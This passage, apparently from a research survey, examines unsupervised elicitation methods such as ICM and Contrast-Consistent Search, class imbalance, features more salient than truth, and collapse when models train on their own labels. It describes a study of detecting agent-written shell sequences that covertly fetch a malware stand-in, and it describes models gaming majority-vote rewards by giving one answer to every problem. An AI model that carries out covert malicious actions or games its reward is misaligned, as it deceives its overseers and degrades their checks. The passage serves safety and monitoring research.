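The experiment is also relevant to a disagreement about why ICM works. Wen and colleagues consider mutual predictability the most important part, because the best runs without the rules were often as good as those with them. In the comments on their announcement, one person replicating the work thought that consistency and the words naming the concept, such as "truthfulness", mattered much more. The mentor of a follow-up project also became more skeptical about mutual predictability. On Alpaca at least, mutual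 predictability isn't enough, since nearly every run without the rules failed.

### When most items really share a label

One label is often much more common than the other. Suppose 99 of every 100 command sequences on a company's computers are safe and one is malicious. Labeling them all safe is 99% accurate but misses the attack. A penalty that forces an even split would not solve this problem, because the method would then flag 50 sequences, at least 49 of them wrongly. Its accuracy would be at most 51% even if it caught the attack.

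Imbalance also makes fixation more likely, even if every label is correct. If we draw eight examples at random from this data, there is about a 92% chance that all eight are safe, in which case the prompt contains only one label, as in the all-cat prompts. The chance is 72% with 32 examples and still 28% with 128.

Accuracy is a poor measure here because the 99 safe sequences outweigh the one malicious sequence. A better measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen malicious sequence gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half. If every sequence gets the same score, the AUROC is 0.5. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the AUROC, so a model that calls everything safe can still have a high AUROC if it gives malicious sequences slightly higher suspicion scores.

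How common attacks are affects a detector's usefulness but not its AUROC. If the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.87 can catch about 77% of attacks while wrongly flagging 20% of safe sequences. Among 10,000 sequences with 100 attacks, it would flag 77 attacks and 1,980 safe sequences, so about one in 27 flagged sequences would be an attack.

### Stress tests on imbalanced data

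*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* tested this situation with sequences of ten shell commands that GPT-4o mini had written while working on a task. Sequences were safe if the model was only trying to do the task, and malicious if it was also trying to download and run a harmless stand-in for malware, which it succeeded in doing on the tenth command. The full dataset had 3,438 sequences from 157 tasks, and no task appeared in both the training and test sets.

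The researchers made the training set 50%, 99% or 100% safe and measured how well each method then ranked the test sequences. They tested prompting methods and linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. The unsupervised probes included Contrast-Consistent Search and one based on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the activations for opposite answers differ most. They used golden labels to choose which end of each unsupervised probe's direction means safe. They ran all the methods with Llama 3.1 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters.

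When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that used those unlabeled sequences exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The best result came from a probe that avoided the imbalance by not using them. Researchers trained it on correctly labeled claims from an easy dataset about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to the commands. Its AUROC was 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the smaller model, where Contrast-Consistent Search reached 0.75 when the training set was balanced.

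Canavan and colleagues report that the unsupervised methods did poorly even when half the training sequences were safe, because of salient features such as length. Safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths on average, so sorting them by length would not separate the two. The data also contain a possible shortcut, because a weaker model had written at least one of the commands in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones. A method could gain some accuracy by recognizing the weaker model's commands instead of an attack.

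The researchers also varied the share of correct solutions in a GSM8K training set from 0% to 100%, using the smaller model. Contrast-Consistent Search and the PCA probe did significantly worse than with a balanced set when every solution was correct, but about as well or better when every solution was incorrect.

The first result is expected from how these probes work. The method adds "True" to one copy of each claim and "False" to the other, then subtracts each group's average activation to remove the effect of the added word. If all the claims are correct, every copy ending in "True" is right and every copy ending in "False" is wrong, so the subtraction should also remove the difference between right and wrong. The same should happen when all the claims are incorrect, but it didn't, which surprised the researchers. One possible but untested explanation is that incorrect solutions vary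 in how obviously wrong they are, so some information about correctness would remain after the subtraction.

None of these tests included ICM or methods that fine-tune the model. The researchers used bootstrapped prompting instead of ICM because Shrivastava and colleagues had found that it labels about as accurately with much less compute. ICM's consistency rules might make a difference on GSM8K, where different answers to a problem conflict. Command sequences don't conflict in this way, because two separate sequences can both be safe. A user could add the opposite claim about each sequence, that it is malicious, and require exactly one of the two claims to be True, but calling every sequence safe would still satisfy that rule.

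## Coherent labels for the wrong concept

A user can spot a constant labeling by counting the labels, but counting won't expose a labeling that uses True and False in plausible proportions and follows a feature other than the one the user asked about, such as a politician's party instead of the accuracy of their statements. Researchers usually explain this failure by saying that the other feature was more salient to the model. That explains little unless salience is defined independently of what the method found.

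### Measuring salience in advance

A feature is salient to a model if the model readily uses it to predict labels. Salience depends on how soon the model guesses that the labels follow the feature and how confidently it can then predict them. These correspond to a rule's prior probability and its reliability in the toy model. The two can differ widely: a model can easily check whether a poem contains a certain word, but it is unlikely to guess that the labels depend on that word.

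In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) found a way to compare how salient two features are to a model before running any labeling method. They gave GPT-3 sixteen labeled examples that both features explained equally well. In one prompt, every text labeled 1 was a positive movie review and every text labeled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the labels could stand for sentiment or for subject. They then tested the model on items where the two features imply different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews. If the model labels most of these items by sentiment, sentiment is the more salient feature. If it labels half of them by sentiment, it has no preference.

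On reviews, GPT-3 strongly favored sentiment over length, final punctuation or the presence of a word such as "food". On comments from news sites, it had no clear preference between toxicity and features such as length or the religion mentioned. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the base model instead labeled 88% of the items by genre, such as government text or fiction, while a version trained to follow instructions did so for only 29%. ICM uses base models, so the 88% figure is more relevant here, although GPT-3 is old and newer models may differ.

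Naming the intended feature in an instruction barely changed the base model's behavior. On average, agreement with the named feature rose by 1.6 percentage points when it was the dataset's standard feature and fell by 2.4 points when it was an alternative. Replacing the labels 0 and 1 with words that fit the feature, such as "short" and "long", worked much better, with gains of 12 and 16 points. ICM uses True and False for every task and names the concept only in the text of each claim, so the user may have limited control over which feature the model picks up.

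This test can only compare features that somebody has thought of. Comparing a feature with truth also requires items whose truth is already known, and these may all be easy. The result can also depend on the number of examples. In the toy model, a predictor given 16 ambiguous examples still follows the truth when the two features disagree, but one given 25 follows the exclamation mark. An ICM prompt can contain many more than 25 examples.

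Without such a test, researchers can only infer which feature is most salient from what the method found. The claim that the method found the most salient feature is then true by definition, and it doesn't help anyone predict what the method will find on new data.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

The debate about salient features began with Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method for finding what a model knows from its internal activations. Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They argued that truth has a structure few other features share, because a statement and its negation must have opposite truth values.

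For each yes-or-no question, CCS records the model's activations for one copy answered "Yes" and one answered "No". After subtracting each group's average activation, as described in the previous section, it trains a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability that the answer is true. If $p_i^+$ and $p_i^-$ are the probabilities for the two copies of question $i$, the probe minimizes

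$$L_{\text{CCS}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p_i^+-(1-p_i^-)\big]^2+\min\{p_i^+,p_i^-\}^2\Big)$$

The first term penalizes inconsistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. Used alone, it has the trivial solution of answering 0.5 to everything. The second term removes this solution by rewarding confidence, so two probabilities of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.01. The confidence term also has a trivial solution, setting both probabilities to zero, but the consistency term then adds a loss of 1.

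The subtraction also rules out a constant labeling. It makes the differences between the "Yes" and "No" activations add up to zero across the training questions. A linear probe answers "Yes" when its weighted sum of the entries in a question's difference is positive. These weighted sums also add up to zero across the questions, so they can't all be positive. CCS avoids the simplest degenerate answers, but its loss has no term for whether the answers are true.

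Over ten datasets and five models, CCS was 71.2% accurate on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. Burns's team also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. With one model, UnifiedQA, this lowered the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. But they found that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the model may have been reacting to an unusual prompt rather than to the errors.

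Burns and colleagues concluded that truth is itself a salient feature, since CCS sometimes worked with a single question and the PCA probe, which ignores consistency, reached 70.1%. The PCA result also means that the consistency loss added only about one percentage point. CCS succeeded mostly because truth was the largest remaining difference between the copies in these datasets. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the subtraction removes the most salient difference, the added word, but the next most salient one isn't necessarily knowledge.

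### Why any feature can minimize the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss can't identify truth. Their first theorem takes any function $h$ that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Now suppose a probe outputs $p_i^+=h(q_i)$ and $p_i^-=1-h(q_i)$. The two terms of the loss become

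$$\big[h(q_i)-(1-(1-h(q_i)))\big]^2=0,\qquad \min\{h(q_i),\,1-h(q_i)\}^2=0$$

The second term is zero because one of the two values is always 0. The loss can't be negative, so this probe is optimal, and its answers are exactly $h$. With 1,000 questions, any of the $2^{1000}$ possible sets of answers can achieve zero loss.

Real probes only output values strictly between 0 and 1, so the second theorem starts from any probe and any target set of answers. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the target, replace $p_i^+$ with $1-p_i^+$ and $p_i^-$ with $1-p_i^-$. The expression inside the consistency term changes sign, but its square stays the same. For the confidence term, the theorem uses a symmetric version:

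$$\min\{p_i^+,\ p_i^-,\ 1-p_i^+,\ 1-p_i^-\}^2$$

The replacement only reorders these four numbers, so this term doesn't change either. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 mean "Yes" and give a loss of 0.01 + 0.01. After the replacement they are 0.1 and 0.8, which mean "No" and give the same loss. The original confidence term lacks this symmetry because it only rewards values near 0. A probe restricted to one constant output would minimize the original loss at 0.4, and the researchers saw no reason to want that downward bias.

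The theorems show that these probes exist as mathematical functions. They don't show that a linear probe can represent all of them, and it can't represent the constant labeling. They also don't show which of these probes will result from training. Farquhar and colleagues say this depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure, and that there is no general reason to expect any of these to favor knowledge.

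### What the probes found instead

They tested this mainly with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, by adding distracting features to standard datasets. They trained probes from 50 random starting points and compared CCS with PCA and with k-means, which sorts activations into two clusters.

One experiment classified movie reviews as positive or negative, with "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on sentiment, which had been high, fell to about 50%, no better than chance. PCA and k-means instead separated the Banana prompts from the Shed prompts with high accuracy. CCS did so only from some starting points, but a substantial number of its probes separated the two groups with 100% accuracy.

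Another experiment replaced these words with the opinion of a character named Alice, which was randomly positive or negative for each review. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment. They may not have found a representation of what Alice believes, because, as the researchers point out, a probe could get the same result by detecting whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt. The prompt also described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, which may make a model more likely to agree with her. Neither explanation applies to the experiment with Banana and Shed.

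In a subtler version of the experiment, the prompt never included Alice's answer to the test question. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and the examples in the prompt showed that Alice, an anti-capitalist, always answered wrongly when the topic was a company. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer, although they did well on other topics. PCA and k-means still mostly gave the right answer.

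A probe trained with correct labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations still contained the right answers, but the unsupervised methods had found something else. The effect was weaker in T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions. In the opinion experiment, the prompt had to state Alice's view several times before the probes clearly followed it.

The choice of prompt mattered even without a planted feature. On TruthfulQA, Chinchilla's results improved when the prompt asked for literal answers that avoid common myths. A user without golden labels cannot tell which prompt works best.

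Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have a similar problem even if they use more structure than negation. Predicting text from the internet requires some grasp of what different people believe, and a person's beliefs are often about as consistent as the truth. Farquhar and colleagues attribute to Burns the possible reply that a model has only a few such truth-like features, so people could list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge. They doubt this, because it is useful for a model to represent the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, as well as common superstitions.

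### Whether mutual predictability avoids the problem

Wen and colleagues cite this criticism and say that ICM addresses it with mutual predictability. They are right that the theorems don't apply to ICM. The CCS loss treats each question separately, so reversing one answer doesn't change the loss. In ICM, reversing a label changes how well the model can predict that label and the others. If someone labels 2,000 items by flipping coins, the model can do no better on average than a probability of 0.5 per label. The total log probability is then about −1,386, far below the −211 it gets when each label has a probability of 0.9. The joint probability that Qiu and colleagues use also comes from the pretrained model and distinguishes random labels from predictable ones in the same way.

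The first theorem has a counterpart for ICM's consistency rules. As in the toy model, a labeling by any feature that picks out exactly one claim in each contradictory pair breaks no rule, so only mutual predictability can distinguish between such features.

Scoring labels by how well the model predicts them from one another can reject an arbitrary feature that the model can't detect, but not one that it detects easily. Labels that follow Banana and Shed would be very easy to predict from one another once the model had noticed the pattern. ICM's search builds on the model's early guesses, so whether it would reach those labels depends on how soon the model notices. The claim by Wen's team is thus correct for most of the functions in the theorem, but the features that misled CCS in practice were conspicuous.

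ICM outperformed CCS by 10 to 28 points on ordinary benchmarks. Even with its best layer and direction, CCS scored only 67% on GSM8K, 63% on TruthfulQA and 53% on Alpaca. But the model was fine-tuned on ICM's labels, whereas CCS only trained a linear probe on fixed activations. None of these datasets contained a planted distraction either, so the comparison doesn't show how ICM behaves when another feature is more salient than the truth.

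The survey experiments by Mahbub and colleagues, in which ICM inferred a named group's opinions, offer some support for the worry about other people's beliefs. ICM's labels significantly improved predictions for both Democrats and Republicans, who disagree on many of the same questions, but not for Independents. A model that used ICM's labels as examples also contradicted itself less often than one that used the golden labels. So several incompatible sets of answers can be coherent to the same model, and checking for contradictions won't reveal whose views they are. However, the prompt in these experiments said whose opinions to infer, so they don't show that ICM would adopt a group's views when the prompt asks for the truth.

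### A concept that the task never mentions

ICM's failure on the poem test is of a different kind. Wen and colleagues designed the task to be impossible for ICM, using poems by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. ICM did no better than chance at finding an unstated preference for poems about the sun.

The researchers conclude that ICM can't elicit a concept unless it is salient to the model. The feature in this test was easy to detect, since the word "sun" appears in the text, but it wasn't salient because nothing indicated that the word mattered. This fits the finding by Si and colleagues that GPT-3 made little use of individual words when sentiment explained the labels equally well.

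If the model could apply the sun rule after seeing labels that follow it, those labels might be more mutually predictable than a ranking by quality, because quality is harder to judge. The search would then have missed the highest-scoring labeling, and a more thorough search might have found it. Comparing the scores of the two labelings would show whether this happened, but the published result includes only the accuracy.

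No algorithm can infer an unstated preference that is unrelated to anything it has seen. The poem test therefore differs from a case where the prompt names the intended concept but the method labels by another one. A better description of the task would fix the failure on the poem test, but it may not help if the model tends to ignore the description.

Accuracy can't distinguish a model that finds no pattern from one that labels by a salient but irrelevant feature. It is about 50% in both cases if the classes are balanced and the feature is unrelated to the intended concept. Mutual predictability is low in the first case, because the model's probabilities stay near 0.5, so the user can tell that something is wrong. In the second case it is high, just as it would be for a correct labeling, so it doesn't reveal the error.

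### Planted features in math problems

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* tested what happens when the prompt does name the concept. The researchers used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model and compared prompting methods with several kinds of probe. In one set of experiments, each GSM8K problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the task was to pick the more correct one. They added one of three features to a randomly chosen solution in each pair.

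| Added feature | How the researchers added it | Typical change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement by a character | The prompt says that a professor gave the same answer | Fell by more than 10 points |
| Punctuation | The solution has extra exclamation points, question marks and periods | Within 5 points |
| Tense | The solution is in the past or future tense | Within 2 points |

The figures describe only most of the methods. The researchers suggest that the professor's agreement did the most harm because it was the most salient feature. This inference is circular in the way described above, because they had no separate measure of salience. A test like the one Si's team ran would have provided that measure, since all three features were known in advance.

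A drop of 10 points could also come from following the professor on only some of the problems. A method that was 80% accurate before would lose 10 points if it followed the professor on a third of the problems and worked as before on the rest. Following the professor on every problem would give an accuracy of 50%, because the professor was right half the time.

The professor's answer also differs from punctuation and tense because, in ordinary text, it is evidence about which solution is correct. A model that can't solve a problem may rely on the professor as a way of judging correctness, and be wrong because the professor happens to be unreliable. This is still a serious problem for users, who may want the model's own judgment because the available experts are wrong. But it is weaker evidence that the model has stopped labeling by correctness.

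### Political statements and online comments

The experiments on political statements avoid this difficulty. The statements came from PolitiFact, a fact-checking website, and each had one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning. The two labels were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's labels matched political leaning better than correctness, as they should. When the prompt asked about factual correctness, the labels still matched political leaning better for every method except ensembles of PCA probes, which combine the scores of many probes.

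Missing knowledge may explain part of this result. Many political claims involve specific figures or events, and a model with 8 billion parameters may lack the information needed to verify them. If so, labels for factual correctness would be hard to predict from one another with any search method, while political leaning is often clear from the wording. The user would still get coherent labels for the wrong concept, but a model with more factual knowledge might do better.

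The other dataset, Civil Comments, consists of comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, most methods' labels matched toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness. Bootstrapped prompting was the exception here. Missing knowledge is a less likely explanation for this result, because sexual explicitness is usually visible in the text. The result also shows that salience depends on the alternatives, since GPT-3 had no clear preference for toxicity on the same dataset when the competing features were ones such as length and religion.

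Refining the normalization didn't solve the problem. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* proposed sorting the activations into clusters and subtracting each cluster's average, to remove the most salient differences between them. On the math problems with the professor's opinion, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* found no appreciable improvement over the original subtraction for either CCS or PCA.

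As in the tests on imbalanced data, bootstrapped prompting was tested in place of ICM. It followed political leaning on the PolitiFact statements but was the exception on the comments, so its results don't clearly predict how ICM would behave. Consistency rules are unlikely to change the outcome, because the professor agrees with exactly one solution to each math problem and most political statements don't contradict one another.

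## Confirmation bias when models train on their own labels

Labels that follow the wrong feature do more damage if the model then trains on them, because training makes the feature even easier to predict. The fold version of ICM trains on its own labels, as do several simpler methods. Researchers first studied the problem in image classifiers and, since 2025, in language models that learn math from their own most common answers. In both cases, training on the model's own labels can raise accuracy substantially or ruin it. The result depends partly on how many labels start out wrong and partly on whether the errors have something in common.

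### The feedback loop in pseudo-labeling

Pseudo-labeling starts with a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. A classifier trains on the labeled examples and predicts labels for the rest. It then trains on those predictions, called pseudo-labels, and updates them after each pass through the data. Correct pseudo-labels work like extra labeled data, but training on wrong ones makes the classifier repeat its mistakes with more confidence, so they become harder to correct. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, call this confirmation bias.

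They measured the effects of confirmation bias on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photos sorted into 10 and 100 classes. Their plain version of pseudo-labeling already penalized putting every image in one class. They then added mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels in the same proportions, so an image that is 70% cat and 30% dog is labeled 70% cat and 30% dog. Training on such labels discourages extreme confidence, including confidence in wrong pseudo-labels. The table shows the percentage of validation images that the classifier got wrong.

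| Training method | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labeling | 52.44% | 11.40% | 48.54% |
| At least 16 true labels per batch | 35.08% | 10.90% | 46.60% |
| Mixup | 32.10% | 7.16% | 41.80% |
| Mixup and at least 16 true labels per batch | 13.68% | 6.90% | 38.78% |

With 4,000 labels, mixup alone reduced the error considerably on both datasets. With 500 labels, the error was still 32.10%. Only about one image in each training batch of 100 had a true label, so the pseudo-labels dominated each update. Guaranteeing 16 true labels per batch cut the error to 13.68%. Without either remedy, the unlabeled images seem to have made the classifier worse. Its error was 52.44%, while a classifier trained on the 500 labels alone got about 44% of a separate set of test images wrong.

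How well the remedies worked also depended on the network. With 500 labels and both remedies, a different type of network still had an error of 29.50%. The error fell to 10.94% only after Arazo and colleagues also altered the colors of the training images and randomly switched off parts of the network during training.

Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022), in *Training from a Better Start Point*, studied when confirmation bias does its damage during training. They used a toy dataset of points in two crescent shapes and gave the classifier between 2 and 20 true labels per class. The final pseudo-labels were about equally accurate with 5, 10 or 20 true labels per class, but much less accurate with 2. After the first 25 of 200 training steps, the classifier corrected few of its remaining errors. The researchers then clustered the points to get better pseudo-labels. Supplying these for a short time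 helped most at the very start of training.

ICM has no true labels to add to each batch, so only the base model's prior knowledge can counteract its early errors. That knowledge may be weak on the tasks where people most need help.

### When self-training provably corrects errors

Self-training can also remove errors, as Colin Wei and colleagues proved in 2021 under an expansion assumption. Two items are neighbors if small changes, such as cropping a photo, could make them identical. The proof assumes that any small set of items in a class has many neighbors in that class outside the set, so a cluster of wrong labels always borders a larger number of correctly labeled items.

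The classifier has to match the pseudo-labels as closely as it can while giving the same answer to slightly changed versions of an item. It can't do both where a wrongly labeled cluster meets correctly labeled neighbors. Because the neighbors outnumber the cluster, changing the cluster's labels contradicts fewer pseudo-labels than changing the neighbors' labels would.

The proof requires fewer than a third of the pseudo-labels in each class to be wrong at the start. It also requires every set of items no larger than the wrong part of a class to have a neighborhood more than three times its own size, or one that fills the whole class. Let $c$ be the smaller of this expansion factor and 1 divided by the highest error rate in any class. If $\mu$ is the probability that small changes to an item lead into another class, then

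$$\text{error after training}\le\frac{2}{c-1}\cdot\text{error before training}+\frac{2c}{c-1}\cdot\mu$$

For example, if 10% of the pseudo-labels in each class are wrong, the expansion factor is 5, and the classes never overlap, then $c$ is 5 and training at least halves the error. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a classifier that fits its training objective perfectly.

Errors that follow a salient feature can break these conditions. If the labels depend on an exclamation mark that has nothing to do with truth, half the labels in each class are wrong, which is over the limit of a third. The neighbors of a wrongly labeled item also tend to share its punctuation, and therefore its error. Without golden labels, a user can't check whether the initial errors are within the limit.

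### Starting labels in ICM

Wen, Ankner and colleagues found that ICM recovers fairly well from eight wrong starting labels but often gets stuck if every item starts with a label. The toy model with four rules shows how both can happen.

The predictor's prior favors truth over inverted truth by 990,000 to 1, and each wrong label divides these odds by 4. After eight wrong labels, the odds are about 15 to 1. If the eight items include two of each combination of true or false and with or without an exclamation mark, the predictor then gives the correct label for the ninth item a probability of about 0.75. As correct labels accumulate, the odds improve, and the search corrects the original eight when it returns to them.

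After ten wrong labels, correct and wrong labels are about equally likely, and the outcome depends on which item the search picks next. If it picks a new item, a wrong label is slightly more likely. If it returns to one of the ten, only the other nine wrong labels count as evidence, and the correct label is still almost four times as likely as the wrong one, so the search corrects the label.

Fewer errors can do more harm if they share a pattern. Suppose the eight starting labels follow the exclamation mark instead. Only four of them are wrong, but the odds are about 10 to 1 that the labels depend on the exclamation mark rather than on truth. The search then continues with the wrong rule.

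When eight items are labeled at random, truth remains the most probable rule in 251 of the 256 possible labelings. Random labels on 2,000 items are much riskier. The numbers of wrong and correct labels will usually differ by dozens, and an excess of a little over ten wrong labels is enough to outweigh the prior. This happens in about 40% of random starts, after which the toy predictor moves toward the inverted labeling.

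ICM's search also got stuck when it started from labels the model had predicted without examples. This may be because those labels contain the model's systematic errors, which are easier to predict from one another than random errors are.

### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Label accuracy can fall after a good start. When Shrivastava and colleagues reran ICM, accuracy fell from a peak of about 75% to about 46% on Alpaca, and from about 65% to about 60% on author gender.

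ICM tends to label easy items first, so some decline in accuracy is natural if the model can only guess on the hard ones. This could explain the small drop on author gender, but probably not the drop on Alpaca. If the search had reached 75% accuracy on 128 items and the model had then guessed on another 128, overall accuracy would have been about 63%. Unless the peak came when very few items had labels, the search must have replaced correct labels with wrong ones or labeled the later items worse than chance.

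When the labels collapsed on Alpaca, they may have all become the same, or they may have followed an unrelated feature, such as the length of the replies.

Stopping at peak accuracy would avoid the decline, but a user needs golden labels to find the peak. Shrivastava and colleagues therefore considered it unfair to report the peak as ICM's result, particularly since accuracy stayed high only briefly.

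When models kept relabeling the full GSM8K and Alpaca training sets as they trained, some of the simpler methods collapsed within one or two passes through the data. Keeping the labels fixed prevented this, but on the smaller training sets, one of the methods did significantly worse with fixed labels than with repeated relabeling.

An experiment by Qiu and colleagues gives weaker evidence of a late decline. They used Gibbs sampling, the random version of relabeling, to choose full solutions to 100 GSM8K problems. In each of 40 rounds, a one-billion-parameter Llama model kept a quarter of the current solutions as examples and generated new solutions for the other problems. Over 100 runs, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. When the model kept 85%, accuracy rose by only 2.9 points.

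Qiu and colleagues describe accuracy as leveling off after about 20 rounds. Each run's highest accuracy averaged 45.9%, 10 points above where accuracy ended, but chance could explain this gap. With 100 problems, chance can easily move a round's accuracy by four or five points, so the best of 40 rounds could be about 10 points above a typical one.

Some runs probably did decline. Accuracy peaked around round 20 on average, but the reported standard error implies a standard deviation of about 16 rounds. It would have been about 12 if the peaks had been spread evenly over the 40 rounds, so many runs must have peaked near the beginning or end.

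In some preliminary runs, the sampled solutions narrowed to a few types, a problem called mode collapse. The researchers reduced this by drawing each new solution from either the current prompt or the original one, with equal probability. This limits how far bad examples can spread, but it may also limit progress. If solutions from the original prompt stay about 25% accurate, those from the current prompt must be about 46% accurate to produce the final average of 35.6%.

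### Rewarding the most common answer

Reinforcement learning can create a similar loop. In majority-vote training, a language model typically writes 16 to 64 solutions to a math problem, and the most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label. Solutions that reach it get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. The updated model then writes the solutions for the next vote, so each vote depends on the earlier ones.

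He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyzed what happens to a single problem. Let $p$ be the probability that a solution ends in the majority answer. Each training step also includes a penalty, of strength $\lambda$, for moving away from the current model. If the step reaches the best trade-off between reward and penalty, the new probability is

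$$p_{\text{new}}=\frac{p\,e^{1/\lambda}}{p\,e^{1/\lambda}+1-p}$$

Suppose a mistaken answer has a probability of 0.40, the correct one has 0.35, and $\lambda$ is 1. The mistaken answer's probability rises to 0.64 after one step, 0.83 after two and 0.93 after three, by which point the correct answer's probability has fallen to 0.04. He and colleagues prove that the probability of the initial majority answer approaches 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

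The proof assumes that the same answer stays the most common throughout and that every step makes it more likely. Real training takes only part of the step in the formula, and a probability that keeps rising could still level off below 1. The first assumption is the larger limitation because it rules out correction, even though training on other problems might change which answer is most common.

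To see how often training corrects a wrong answer, He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 25 math problems, one at a time, rewarding confident solutions instead of majority answers. The model's main answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training mostly made the model more confident in its original answer.

They also trained the model on six problems where its most confident solution was usually wrong. Its answers to two other problems then changed from wrong to right. This shows that training on errors can help on other problems, but the result may not be typical, because the model had also corrected those two problems when it trained on them directly.

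### Which training runs collapsed

Three teams ran majority-vote training for longer. He et al. trained their Qwen3 model on DAPO, a set of about 17,000 competition problems. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar et al., 2025) used a larger Qwen model with extra training in math. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen et al., 2026) compared Qwen and Llama models on several subjects.

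| Study | Model | Training problems | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | DAPO | Collapsed after about 1,000 steps with the most stable settings |
| Shafayat and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DAPO | Peaked at about 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed |
| Shafayat and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH | Collapsed after more than two passes through the data |
| Shafayat and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30 problems from AIME 2024 | Stayed stable |
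| Rahman and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Math and science | Improved |
| Rahman and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | Science | Improved, then collapsed after 500 steps |

Before collapsing, some of Shafayat and colleagues' runs roughly doubled the original model's accuracy on other competition problems. On DAPO, the best accuracy was about 75% of what the model reached when it trained on correct answers.

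In Shafayat and colleagues' run on DAPO, the reward jumped just as accuracy on the test problems fell, so the collapse couldn't be detected from the reward alone. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. This corresponds to giving every example the same label. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model answering "0" to every math problem gets the full reward when answers are scored by majority vote.

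Other rewards based on a model's own output failed in different ways. He et al. tested four that measure confidence. When the reward was the probability of the whole solution, answers became very short, because each additional word lowers that probability. When the reward was low average uncertainty about the next word, the model repeated itself, since repeated text is easy to predict. So a model can score high without giving the same answer to everything.

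A fourth measure, self-certainty, rewards next-word probabilities that are far from uniform. He and colleagues found that accuracy declined about as slowly with this reward as with majority votes, and didn't collapse during the first pass through the data. Rahman and colleagues found that it led to collapse in every setting they tried. He and colleagues had tuned the training settings for each reward separately, which may explain some of the difference.

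The run on 30 AIME problems stayed stable, probably because the model soon had nothing left to learn from. Training compares each solution's reward with the average for its problem, so once all the solutions to a problem agree, every reward equals the average and the problem no longer affects the model. With only 30 problems, this happens quickly. On a large dataset, new problems keep pushing the model toward agreement, which it can easily reach by giving the same answer to every problem. A run can therefore be stable even if its answers are wrong. In this run, the model settled on its majority answers, which were only slightly more accurate than the original model's.

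Harder problems seem to speed up the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues saw it sooner on DAPO than on the easier MATH problems. When they trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, the model continued to improve over three passes through the data. On a hard problem, the correct answer is less likely to win the vote, and giving consistent answers is easier to learn than solving the problem.

The model's earlier training also matters. In Rahman and colleagues' tests, only the math-specialized Qwen models improved reliably when trained on majority votes, and Llama models didn't benefit. They then trained a Llama base model further on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, followed by worked solutions with correct final answers. After this, the model did improve from majority votes, so its success depended partly on answers that someone had already checked.

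### Why wrong votes can still help

Majority-vote training can make the majority answer more accurate, which would be impossible if each problem only locked in its initial majority answer. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by noting that the model combines the updates from a whole batch and applies the total to weights that all the problems share. With 64 to 128 problems in a batch, a problem's own solutions account for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it, so a wrong vote has little effect unless many other wrong votes push the model in the same direction.

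They compared the update from majority votes with the one that correct answers would have produced from the same solutions. Part of the difference only makes the step longer or shorter. The rest points sideways and misdirects the model. Let $R$ be the length of this sideways part divided by the length of the correct update. Then

$$R^2=\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

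Here $B$ is the number of problems in the batch, and $\varepsilon$ is the share with a wrong majority answer. A problem's sideways error has typical size $s_e$, and its correct update has typical size $s_g$. The term $\rho_e$ measures how closely the sideways errors from different problems align in direction, and $\rho_g$ measures the same for the correct updates.

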